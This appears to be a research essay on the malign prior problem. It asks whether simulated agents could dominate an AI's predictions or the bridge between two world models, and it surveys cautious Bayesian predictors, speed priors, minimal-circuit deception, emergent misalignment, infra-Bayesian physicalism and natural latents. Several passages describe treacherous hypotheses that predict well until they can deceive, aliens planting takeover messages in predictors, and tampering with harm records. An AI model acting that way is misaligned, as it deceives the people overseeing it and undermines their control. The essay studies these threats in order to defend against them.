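Kosoy turned this idea into an algorithm for yes-or-no questions. She assumed that the hypotheses are deterministic, that the correct one has a weight of at least δ, and that the malign ones have a total weight of at most ε. She also assumed that predictions would be safe if the malign hypotheses were removed, and that asking is always safe. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It answers yes if the hypotheses that predict yes outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all the remaining hypotheses predict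 yes. It answers no under the reverse conditions, and otherwise it asks. The malign hypotheses don't have enough weight to reverse an answer.

While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, each question eliminates about half of it. After that, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, and only about ε/δ are left. The total number of questions is therefore roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, this is about 10 + 1,000 questions. If ε is 2^100 times δ, the second term alone is about 10^30.

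Christiano accepted the analysis and said that the size of ε/δ was now a big open problem. He thought there was a significant chance that it was 2^100 or more, because a difference of 100 bits would not be surprising in models a trillion bits long. Cohen guessed that the intended model was shorter because it does not need the treacherous part. Christiano answered that, as with exec in python^10, the part that computes the truth may take more bits to describe than the whole program that produces it.

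They also disagreed about whether treacherous models would spread out their errors to exhaust the user's patience. Cohen saw little reason for them to, because each failed attempt would hurt the model that made it and benefit the others. Christiano replied that a user who can ask only a billion questions, and who faces a billion competent treacherous models, should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery would cause.

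### Bringing the intended bridge within range

In the comments on Xu's post, Christiano roughly estimated that cautious methods stop working once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability. That leaves one part in a billion for everything else, so the intended hypothesis must come within about 30 bits of the malign ones. This is a practical limit rather than a theorem, and in Kosoy's formula it corresponds to about a billion questions.

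By this standard, caution can deal with a near-tie between two bridges, but not with the 100-bit lead that Kosoy imagined for agents who shorten their bridge rule, or the 450-bit lead that agents had over a 2,000-bit intended bridge in one of the invented examples. A designer facing either lead would first have to reduce it.

Kosoy proposed a two-tier plan of this type in 2017, in the comments on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. The first tier brings the correct hypothesis within range by letting hypotheses use the agent's own source code and a model of physics without adding much complexity. The second makes the agent act conservatively while correct and malicious hypotheses both have noticeable weight.

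For the conservative part, Kosoy imagined an agent that learns its goals by watching a teacher. At some moments, all the likely hypotheses predict the same action from the teacher, and at others they disagree. A malicious hypothesis loses weight whenever the agent observes the teacher at a moment of disagreement, so the disagreements cannot continue forever. But attackers would presumably delay the first one, so a long period of watching is not a sufficient defence. Kosoy suggested that the agent heavily discount times when its hypotheses disagree. It would then learn the teacher's instrumental goals, meaning what the teacher wants to have achieved by the end of the period of agreement as a means to later ends.

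A heating system could apply the same idea to a set of bridges that agree about tonight but disagree about next July. It would warm the house tonight and keep the boiler in good order, but not commit to any plan for the summer. One participant in the discussion compared the proposal to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a program declines to label cases it is uncertain about, and thought it would be a decent approach if instrumental goals were enough.

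### Cautious Bayesian predictors

More recent work applies the same kind of caution to an AI's proposed actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to consulting a committee when one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote can go wrong, but the true risk of an action cannot be higher than the highest risk that any member predicts. Their formal version uses the same kind of top set as the imitation method. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, where δ is now the acceptable chance of failure, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every step,

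true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the top set

Bengio and colleagues tested this rule on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions and "died" if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a very small α, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. They list excessive caution as an open problem because some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data the system has. The 8,192 bridges with built-in exceptions cause the same problem.

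They also consider two theories that differ only in what they count as harm. One counts harm that occurs, and the other counts harm that someone records. While the recording works, no data can favour either theory. A small enough α will probably keep both in the set, so the AI can avoid even a first act of tampering with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harmful. If the recording ever fails, the false record becomes evidence for the wrong theory. The room map and the sensor map differ in the same way, and the ten sunny moments in the thermostat's log were failures of recording.

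In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed set of data, without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds any prediction whose release would raise the estimated risk of harm too much. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are sufficiently rare and that training favours them sufficiently little.

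The theorem defines danger using the same probabilities that the predictor is supposed to approximate, and it assumes that these probabilities reflect the relevant hazards well enough, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a separate question. If an explanation involving a malicious agent came to dominate, they expect that people could detect it by querying the predictor for its explanation of the data. They also expect that the predictor would assign a high probability to the harms such an agent causes, so the guardrail would withhold more predictions.

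The expected extra caution is doubtful for simulated agents, because they attack by controlling the predictions. If their program dominates, they can make it predict that a harmful plan is safe, and the guardrail will let the plan through. Detection looks more promising for a bridge, because the makers can examine its program before they use it. There is no obvious reason for a map from molecules to "warm" and "cold" to run a grid of cells for 10^20 steps and read the answer from one of the cells. If the makers found such a program at the top of their list, they would have good reason to reject it even if it had passed every check.

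## Does penalising long computations remove the agents?

A program that runs a universe until life evolves can be very short, but it takes an enormous number of steps. An obvious defence against simulated agents is therefore to penalise running time as well as length.

### How much does time cost?

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, introduced a prior that gives little weight to data that take a long time to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a variant that is easier to state. In the variant, a program p that takes t(p, x) steps to produce x costs

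length(p) + log₂ t(p, x)

bits, so the prior weight of x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x)

where the sum runs over the programs that produce x. As Abram Demski notes in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018), thinking for twice as long costs the same as one extra bit.

A logarithmic penalty adds 100 bits to a program that runs for 2^100 steps. That is about 10^30 steps, enough to update a grid of 10^15 cells 10^15 times. In one of the invented examples for fixed models, the agents' bridge took 1,550 bits and the intended bridge took 2,000. If the agents' bridge runs for 2^100 steps and the intended bridge for only 2^40, about a trillion, the totals are 1,650 and 2,040 bits, so the agents' bridge still has the lower total.

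| Cost in bits | Intended bridge | Agents' bridge | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 2,000 | 1,550 | 450 |
| Length plus log of time | 2,040 | 1,650 | 390 |
| Twice the length plus log of time | 4,040 | 3,200 | 840 |

The time penalty removes only 60 bits of the agents' lead. The last row is for Schmidhuber's original prior, in which each bit of length effectively counts twice, as Filan and colleagues show. Under that prior, the agents do even better relative to the penalty.

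Filan and colleagues also prove that the strings no program can produce within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. Even at t = 2^100, this bound doesn't protect against the agents, because they give answers that an honest program could also give, and an honest program of 2,000 bits has a weight far below 2^(−100).

A logarithmic time penalty can still reverse the ranking of two maps of similar length, but it doesn't always favour the right one. A room of 40 cubic metres contains about 10^27 molecules of air, so a room map that processes each molecule once incurs a penalty of about 90 bits. A sensor map that can go straight to one cubic centimetre incurs about 64. The penalty therefore favours the sensor map, which is the wrong one, by 25 bits, unless the room map saves time by sampling the molecules.

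Penalising long computations may also remove the advantage of a short program that finds the intended bridge by searching through every map for the best one. With maps of up to 2,000 bits, the search takes roughly 2^2000 steps, which adds a penalty of 2,000 bits, as many as it takes to write the bridge out.

A steeper penalty would keep out evolved civilisations. At one bit per step, 2^100 steps would add about 10^30 bits. But Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table of memorised answers. His less extreme example is a box of bouncing spheres that mostly collide with their near neighbours during training. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, while the fastest checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres mix. Similarly, a fast bridge for the thermostat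 might use the air temperature in only one corner if every room in the log happened to be evenly heated.

Hubinger thinks more varied training data could correct such errors. He expects a move towards speed to increase safety overall, but doubts it could solve the problem alone. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) presents a more hopeful view of combining preferences for speed and simplicity.

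### Agents that take a short cut

Even a heavy penalty on computation time does not help if the program can get the benefit of the agents without simulating their world. Taylor made this objection in 2017, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. A predictor that suspects it may be on one of the aliens' "zoo" planets can reason abstractly about how likely this is, without simulating the galaxy around it. It might use something like a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved. A program that reasons this way can be both short and fast.

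One commenter didn't see how this would work, since the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would send. That objection is fair if the aliens' message is arbitrary, but weaker if the message follows from their interests, because the reasoner could then work out roughly what they want.

Zoos are no threat to a map between two fixed models, but Taylor's point about short cuts still applies. A bridge could contain a reasoner written out directly instead of a world in which one evolves. If that took 70 more bits but avoided a 100-bit penalty for long computation, the bridge would still score 30 bits better. However, the reasoner's aim would also have to be written in, which isn't necessary for an evolved agent. Replacing that aim with "translate correctly" would give an honest program, which might be shorter or longer depending on how many bits it takes to define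 a correct translation.

Christiano's version of the problem came up in a discussion with Michael Cohen. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen had invited criticism of a proposed AI design and paid for the best of it. Wei Dai received 120 dollars for a comment on how briefly one can describe simulated aliens who predict accurately, and Christiano received 35 dollars for pointing out that the aliens could turn simple world models into fast approximations.

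Suppose, with invented figures, that the laws of physics take 300 bits to state but run very slowly, and that a fast approximation full of special tricks takes 10,000 bits. A program that states the approximation directly gets a penalty of at least 10,000 bits under a speed prior. Simulated scientists can start from the laws and work out the tricks. If describing the scientists takes 200 bits and their running time adds a penalty of 100, the total for their program is 600 bits, including the 300 for the laws.

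Cohen replied that a search procedure without agents could find the same approximation. Christiano answered that a brute-force search would be far too slow to have any weight under a speed prior. The search would have to be clever, and he asked Cohen for one that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on speed or simplicity. Cohen had no specific algorithm in mind, but observed that the powerful algorithms people have found useful tend to have short descriptions. The same disagreement applies to a long bridge, which a simple search or a team of scientists might discover.

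### Could the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Christiano thought the heaviest penalties on long computations might remove the agents. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could ever be a "daemon", an agent that performs well only because this serves its own ends. Here, a circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops, and its size is the number of gates. Every step of a computation needs its own gate, so a long simulation needs a very large circuit.

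Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not contain such an agent. If an agent inside a circuit goes through complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and always decides that it should, one could replace this reasoning with the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, and nothing in it could later decide to predict badly. Christiano could not turn this argument into a proof. The agent's reasoning might be so mixed with the useful computation, or so deliberately scrambled, that no efficient method could separate them. A proof would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it.

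Hubinger argued for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He treats a task as a set of states in which a policy chooses actions and collects rewards, and he calls a policy deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one state.

1. Take a set of varied tasks, such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least B across the set works by searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running it.
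2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, this search finds and runs a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task. It begins by choosing one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and then proceeds exactly as that task would. Nothing leads from one original task to another.
4. Any circuit's expected reward on the large task equals its average reward across the original ones. The smallest circuit that reaches B is therefore the same circuit as before, and it is deceptive in some state of the large task.

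The last two steps are sound, but they prove less than the title suggests. A commenter noted that "deceptive" could stand for any property, and that the proof never uses the assumption about searching. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, so can the smallest circuit for a single task. Everything else depends on the first two assumptions.

Hubinger believes them because a fast search for a policy finds whichever one is easiest to reach, which is likely to be a simple policy and not necessarily the fastest. The preference for simplicity that the designers tried to avoid therefore returns inside the circuit. Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would search at all when it could have the right policies built in. Hubinger answered that built-in policies take more room with every task, so with enough tasks a learning procedure must take less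 room. For instance, no table could cover every possible convex (bowl-shaped) function, but one short method finds the lowest point of any of them.

By this reasoning, a narrow bridge is safer than a broad one. The thermostat's bridge gets no labelled examples as input and always answers the same question, so a learning procedure inside it would waste gates. A bridge that had to translate any concept, using examples supplied with the question, would look much more like Hubinger's large task. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation time may be part of a solution but cannot be all of it.

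### Simple physics, cheap bridge rules

Kosoy suggested charging for time in one place only. She wanted a prior that expects the laws of physics to be short, even if they are slow to run, and expects bridge rules to be quick to run, even if they are long. Her sketch draws a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program h from the universal prior.
2. Draw a number n from a simple distribution with a very long tail, for example with probabilities proportional to n^(−1−α) for a small α.
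3. Draw at random a finite automaton with n states, a machine whose only memory is which of its states it is in.
4. Feed the output of h into the automaton and use what comes out as the prediction.

The program represents physics, and the automaton represents the bridge rule. Kosoy hoped that giving every bridge rule a large allowance in advance would remove the agents' gain from a shorter one. She also hoped for a theorem that two agents in the same universe with about the same information would reach similar beliefs as α approaches zero.

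Christiano had tried something similar and run into trouble with "giant" universes that carry out every possible computation. The physics of such a universe is trivial, which leaves the bridge rule to pick out the computation one wants. Kosoy replied that picking it out would take many bits. To select a program of n bits, the automaton must contain a particular pattern of about n states, and the chance that a random automaton with m states contains it is roughly m^(−n). If n is 100 and m is a million, moving 100 bits of program into the bridge rule would take about 2,000 bits.

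The same estimate seems to count against the intended bridge rule, if that rule also needs a particular arrangement of many states, and the sketch doesn't explain how to avoid this. Christiano had a broader worry that an attacker could exploit any gap the designers left, since short bridge rules are only one of the agents' advantages. Kosoy thought many gaps would be harmless. If a prior favours a certain kind of universe, the agents it favours will have evolved in that kind of universe and will tend to target similar ones, so they will compete less well with the true hypothesis where the universe is different.

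When both models are fixed, we can choose only the automaton. It cannot feasibly simulate a civilisation, because even a grid of 64 cells has 2^64 possible configurations and the automaton would need a state for each. But an automaton that tallies fast and slow molecules also needs a state for each value of the count, and a random automaton is unlikely to connect those states in the right order.

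### Does training a neural network select for agents?

In practice, designers would probably train a neural network on the checked cases rather than search through programs. They would adjust the network's numerical parameters (or weights) until its answers fit those cases. Christiano argued in 2020 that this approach has a version of the same problem.

Christiano starts from the definition of a universal prior P: for any other computable prior Q, there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for all x. Universal priors therefore converge on the same conclusions given enough data, but they can differ a great deal when data is limited. Christiano thinks that choosing a random program is a poor way to form beliefs. An agent with time to think could do better before seeing any data, for instance by considering only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its decisions matter. If describing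 such an agent takes few bits compared with the improbability of the data, the best explanation will describe the data indirectly, through the agent. Christiano expects neural networks, which can also represent a very broad range of hypotheses, to find such indirect explanations too.

He worried that the learned reasoner might generalise badly to questions that designers care about, or that it might predict well only as a means to some other end and stop doing so when nobody could check. He said it was unclear how serious these problems are in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance that they would matter. His preferred remedy was to give the system a better prior from the start, so that no reasoner inside it could gain an advantage by having a better one.

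How far this applies to a network depends partly on its design. Christiano considers networks without shared weights probably benign, and Taylor compares using them to imposing a severe penalty on computation. Few systems in use are of this kind, because almost all realistic learning procedures are strongly biased towards simplicity, for example through shared weights, as Christiano wrote in 2018. Language models apply the same weights to every word they read or write.

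In a 2024 debate with Hubinger, a critic of such arguments made a more general reply. The critic said that training searches over the parameters of one circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, not over programs or circuits of different lengths. The critic concluded that results about the universal prior, speed priors and smallest circuits are irrelevant. Hubinger answered that adapting the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size was trivially easy. The critic asked for an example, but the exchange ended without one.

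The critic is right about time. A network that performs a trillion operations per word and writes a million words of reasoning before it answers performs 10^18 operations in total, about a trillionth of 2^100. That is too few to evolve a civilisation from scratch, but the network could still reason about one or contain a learned agent of its own.

But a fixed size does not by itself remove the preference for short descriptions. Suppose every program must be exactly 1,000 bits long. A program that needs only 300 bits leaves 700 free, so it has 2^700 versions, while a program that needs 400 has 2^600. A version picked at random is therefore 2^100 times as likely to be of the shorter program, just as under the universal prior. Experiments are needed to find out whether the parameters of a trained network behave like this.

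When developers train a language model further on harmful examples from one narrow area, it can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict this. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared this general misbehaviour with misbehaviour confined to the narrow area. They got models to learn the narrow kind by adding a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without the penalty, training tended towards general misbehaviour, which fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances to the model.

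The lesson for a bridge is that a network may learn a much broader rule than its examples call for, and its designers may not foresee which rule. The experiments compare two ways of misbehaving, neither of which involves a program that runs a world, so they do not test for simulated agents.

Later work also suggests that the preference depends heavily on the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote training examples from advice into computer code, or the reverse, without changing their content. This reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful data develop the same internal representation of misalignment. Li and colleagues found that the representations matched closely between models trained on medical and financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match),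 but essentially not at all between models trained on medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once mostly because of the length of the responses. If the format and length of examples matter this much, how the makers write their log could affect which bridge they get.

### Is it wasteful to run someone smarter than yourself?

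Christiano thinks the malign prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. A predictor with limited resources should use them to be as smart as possible. He wrote in the discussion of Xu's post that if it finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself, it is doing a terrible job of using those resources. Deleting the malign hypotheses would not fix this, because it would make the predictor even less capable.

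Kosoy replied that the predictor reasons about what kinds of attacker are likely and infers what they would do, without literally simulating them. This need not waste anything. Christiano agreed that this was better but still thought it a bad way to learn about the world, because the predictor could learn what those agents have learned and apply it directly instead of reasoning about agents who reason about the world.

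For a bridge, inferring the agents' answers looks especially roundabout. The agents give the correct translation on the checked cases, so a program that infers their answers has to work out that translation as well. It must also consider whether they would lie this time, and a penalty on computation counts against that extra step.

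## Can the agents' advantage be removed by changing what is selected?

A penalty on running time counts against the agents' program but doesn't remove its other savings. Designers could instead change what a candidate has to describe, so that using simulated agents saves less, or they could admit only candidates that such agents could not steer.

### Giving the AI its own source code

When an AI chooses a world model and a bridge rule together, an honest program may need many bits to find the AI's camera. The first part of Kosoy's 2017 plan, in the comments on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, was to let hypotheses refer to the AI's source code using almost no bits. An honest program could then search space and time for that code and read the inputs the code receives. Kosoy thought designers might also supply a model of physics that hypotheses could refer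 to using almost no bits.

An invented example shows why they might need both. With Wyeth's way of counting, an ordinary program took L + 150 bits, where L is the length of a description of our universe. The agents' program took L + 120 bits, including 60 for their own universe. Suppose an instruction to find a given piece of code and read its inputs takes 30 bits.

| What hypotheses can use free | Ordinary program | Program with agents |
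|---|---|---|
| Nothing | L + 150 | L + 120 |
| The AI's source code | L + 30 | 90 |
| The source code and a model of our universe | 30 | 90 |

The source code alone may help the agents more than the honest program. The agents' program can run their universe and search it for a simulated copy of the AI. Because the code identifies the AI, the agents no longer need L bits to single out our universe, and they win if L is more than 60. Adding a free model of our universe puts the honest program 60 bits ahead. But the designers would need a correct model, and if theirs is only approximate, the honest program needs extra bits to correct it.

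In the post itself, Taylor worried about aliens who live in our own universe, where being given a model of physics helps them as much as it helps us. She imagines people who use an inductor (a predictor such as Solomonoff's) to find out what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. The inductor models itself as a physical device that could be in any of various places in the universe. The aliens guess what data the people will give it. They then build many inductors and feed them the same data, followed by a message that would help the aliens take over if people read it. If most of the inductors that receive this data belong to the aliens, the people's inductor will predict the aliens' message.

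Perhaps an inductor could learn to recognise simulated surroundings. The aliens could then use their zoos of real planets instead, and send nanobots to influence what the person in the room writes.

A natural Earth will usually affect more of the universe than a zoo, so Taylor considered giving extra weight to inductors whose predictions guide influential decisions. To measure influence, though, designers must know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If they wrongly count an empty region of space as valuable, the aliens can give their zoos access to it to raise the zoos' weight. Taylor was pessimistic about finding the right measure before one can make predictions, and she reports that Christiano was too.

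Providing source code without counting its length usually makes no difference to a map between two fixed models, because the map does not have to find a camera. It could shorten the intended bridge if the new model covers the whole universe, since the bridge would then have to locate the right room. "The room around this thermostat's code" may take far fewer bits than directions to one house. But agents could use the same code to aim at this thermostat, so the number of bits s they need to aim would fall along with the intended bridge's length t. For a program that has to find a person, her genome might serve the same purpose, although it would also match an identical twin if she has one.

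### Doing without bridge rules

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes the bridge rule from the hypothesis. Its hypotheses describe the world without mentioning anyone's observations. A mathematical operation, the bridge transform, then determines which programs the world is running. If the world is running the AI's source code on a certain input, the hypothesis predicts that the AI will observe that input.

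The test works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a joint belief about the physical world and about what programs output. The two are connected. For example, the number on a calculator's screen depends on the answer to 7 × 9.
2. Choose a program whose output is uncertain. Suppose first that it outputs 0, then that it outputs 1.
3. Compare what the physical world would be like in the two cases. If the two descriptions have nothing in common, the world is running the program. If they are identical, there is no evidence that it is. If they overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability.

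Kosoy gave Filan the example of an AI checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The program to test is the AI's own code with a red room as input. The AI first supposes that this program raises its left hand, and then supposes that it raises its right hand instead. If the world described by the hypothesis would differ between the two cases, the AI is seeing a red room somewhere in that world.

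Φ is the set of possible physical states, and Γ is the set of possible assignments of outputs to programs. The bridge transform turns a belief about Γ × Φ into one about Γ × 2^Γ × Φ. The new middle term is a subset of Γ containing the assignments that are consistent with the physical world. If all the assignments in this subset give 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, the world has computed 7 × 9 somewhere. The agent is "infra-Bayesian" because it uses a set of probability distributions instead of just one and prepares for the worst of them. This lets it remain undecided about what its own code will do.

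If there is no bridge rule to shorten, the agents no longer save bits on locating the camera but, as Christiano pointed out, they keep the anthropic update. Suppose the agents' universe takes 60 bits to describe, and some decision in our universe is important enough that they can single out our universe with k fewer bits than it takes to describe it directly. If the ordinary hypothesis takes L bits, the agents' hypothesis takes L + 60 − k, which is shorter only if k is more than 60. Xu's rough figures for the anthropic update come to only 30 to 40 bits.

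Kosoy answered that cautious methods could now deal with the remaining malign hypotheses. Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules would bring the honest hypothesis within the roughly 30 bits that such methods need. On the figures above, the honest hypothesis would be 20 to 30 bits ahead, but it could fall behind if the agents' universe were simpler.

A theorem might settle the matter. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe will reach the same beliefs. That would rule out the disagreements between an AI and its user that she blames on Cartesian priors. When she suggested this to Christiano, she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of the theorem. Kosoy and Appel establish basic properties of the bridge transform for finite sets, but give no bounds on how well their agents learn. Kosoy told Filan that it should be possible to prove some simple bounds. For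 instance, an agent that can learn which universe it is in from a harmless experiment should do as well as if it had known from the start.

The theory also has an unusual answer to Taylor's aliens, because it does not count copies. Kosoy asks whether an AI running on two servers side by side is two copies, and whether it is still two if the servers are combined into one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no clear place to draw the line, so her agents consider only whether the world runs them on a given input. A million alien inductors with the same input would count for no more than one. The agent also takes no responsibility for what a copy does if someone started that copy with false memories, so simulators would have to run the agent through its whole history to influence it.

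*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also puts agents inside their own hypotheses. But these agents predict their observations and actions from a Solomonoff prior, so a shorter way to read off those observations and actions might still be an advantage.

### Values as programs

Kosoy and Appel also discuss maps between world models. Each hypothesis could describe physics in any terms, provided it included a map to the terms in which the agent's values are defined. They object that such a map is "essentially a bridge rule" and that the same attack works against it, except that simulated agents would write down how our world looks in the terms that define those values instead of what a camera sees.

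This is the published argument closest to the concern about bridges. It applies when a hypothesis supplies both the physics and the map. If the designers have already fixed the new model, attackers can't replace it with a universe that suits them, and the map itself has to include the u bits that describe the attackers' world.

Kosoy and Appel avoid the map by defining values over programs. In their theory, an agent that wants diamonds wants the world to run simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. The thermostat's makers could treat its old model as a program and give the thermostat the goal of having the world run that program with the room warm. The bridge transform would determine whether the molecules in the house were running it that way. Nobody would choose a map by its length, so the agents would have no t to beat.

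But the makers might not like the result. Kosoy told Filan that, on this view, a simulation of a thing is as good as the thing, so the heating system could satisfy its goal by simulating a warm room while the occupant of the real room froze.

What Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle also restricts what such an agent can want. The agent can never be sure that a program is not running, because a finer description of the world might reveal that it is. For example, structures smaller than quantum fields might encode suffering people. An agent that prepares for the worst case must therefore assume that any program it dislikes is running, whatever it does. In Kosoy's framework it can only prefer more programs to fewer. If it cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, it must rank seeing both at least as high as seeing either one, and seeing either one at least as high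 as seeing neither. Kosoy acknowledges that this makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome. The thermostat's makers could ask for a comfortable occupant, but not that no program amounting to her misery run.

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Marcus Ogren (2025) removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform. The original transform accepts every consistent account of which programs are running, including the one in which all of them are. Ogren starts from the accounts in which the physical world determines as few program outputs as possible, and adds back only what the formal conditions require. The agent can then have good reason to think a program is not running, and can prefer that it not run. Ogren proves that the result is always a consistent belief about computations, and that applying the transform again changes nothing. Designers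 can express a wider range of goals with his revision, but a simulated warm room still counts as a warm room under it.

### Judging actions by their consequences

Kosoy had a more direct reply to Taylor's zoos, similar to Matolcsi's advice about his oracle. Even if she might be one of the aliens' copies, she should act as if she were the original on Earth, because the original could affect far more. An agent with the right utility function would reach this conclusion without a separate measure of importance.

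Christiano suggested something similar in the comments on Xu's post. The agent would choose actions by their expected utility, and use Solomonoff induction only to find out how its decisions affect that utility. Something like the universal prior would still determine how much each world counts, but the agent's particular experiences would no longer affect this weighting, so a hypothesis would gain nothing from having a shorter route to the agent's camera. Malign hypotheses might then dominate the agent's expectations about what it will see, but not its judgements about what is valuable.

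Christiano's version goes further than Matolcsi's recommendation to multiply ordinary predictions by their stakes, because it ignores the part of the simulated agents' lead that comes from a shorter bridge rule. If the agents lead by 30 bits, multiplying by the stakes favours the real world only when a real decision matters about a billion times as much as a simulated one. If they lead by 100 bits, it would have to matter 2^100 times as much.

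Simulated agents might still have something to offer the AI. Kosoy compared their attack to acausal bargaining, in which parties who cannot communicate do what the others want because each can work out how the others will respond. An AI that valued diamonds in every universe might help agents who made diamonds in their own universe in return. Its designers could then lose control of what it did in our universe, even though the agents had not deceived it.

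The proposal assumes that the agent already has the right utility function. Christiano warned that if designers define utility by applying Solomonoff induction to the agent's experiences, for instance to learn a human's values, the agent is vulnerable again, with or without bridge rules. Kosoy had identified the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers goals from a teacher's behaviour. Aliens who control the AI's predictions about the teacher also control the goals the AI infers. The proposal may therefore protect an AI that is choosing a world model and a bridge rule, but it gives little protection to one that has to learn what a person values.

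For a map between fixed models, the proposal is circular. The agent's utility function in the new model is U∘φ, de Blanc's composition of the old utility function U with the bridge φ, so the agent can't evaluate consequences until it has a bridge. It also can't rank the candidate bridges by their stakes, because the stakes depend on which bridge it uses. A bridge containing simulated agents could assign a trillion diamonds to the one state those agents want. The proposal also leaves every term in the inequality unchanged.

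### Concepts that any good model must contain

The remaining approach is to restrict the maps. De Blanc looked for maps that preserve the structure of the two models, and a sufficiently weak class of maps cannot simulate a civilisation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which of one model's concepts must also be present in any other model that predicts equally well. This question could lead to a different restriction.

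They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, a quantity that the model uses but that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once we know Λ, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
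- *Redundancy.* Either part is enough to determine Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, it accounts for everything the two parts have in common. That includes Alice's variable, which she can recover from either part, so Bob's variable determines hers. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's variable would have to be a function of each. So, given agreement on the predictions and mediation in both models, a translation is guaranteed exactly when Alice's variable is natural.

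One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one. This suggests a way to reject the thermostat's sensor map, even with the uncorrected log. When the sun shines on the sensor, it warms only the air within a centimetre, so nobody could work out the sensor map's answer from the air on the other side of the room.

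In the exact case, any two natural latent variables over the same parts determine each other. A rule that accepted only such variables would let simulated agents choose only the labels, at least for states with nonzero probability under the models. The values of u, i, o and s would stay the same, but a shorter program would no longer win by giving a different answer.

Exact natural latents are rare, though, because they exist only if some quantity can be computed from either part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow small errors, measured in bits. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first.

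A tolerance that accepts Carol's result might also accept the sensor map. Suppose the log records "warm" 400 times, including the ten false entries, and the rest of the air gives no sign of the sun. The average uncertainty about the sensor map's answer, given the rest of the air, is then about 0.07 bits. For agents who give one false answer in a million, it is about 0.00002 bits. A low average therefore doesn't rule out rare errors, which are all that the agents need.

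A strict test could exclude the intended bridge as well. If the north half of the room is at 18 degrees and the south half at 24, the average is 21, but you can't work that out from either half alone. The room map, which uses the average, therefore fails the redundancy condition whenever the heating is uneven.

A map could instead combine several natural variables, such as the temperatures of the two halves. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation may help. *Research directions in condensation* describes it as a theory of how descriptions of the world divide into conceptual parts. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, illustrate it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has one variable for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. A model's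 score on a set of points compares the total information in all the variables that contribute to those points with the information in the points themselves. If two models score perfectly on every set, each variable in one model, together with the broader variables above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Natural latents are a special case.

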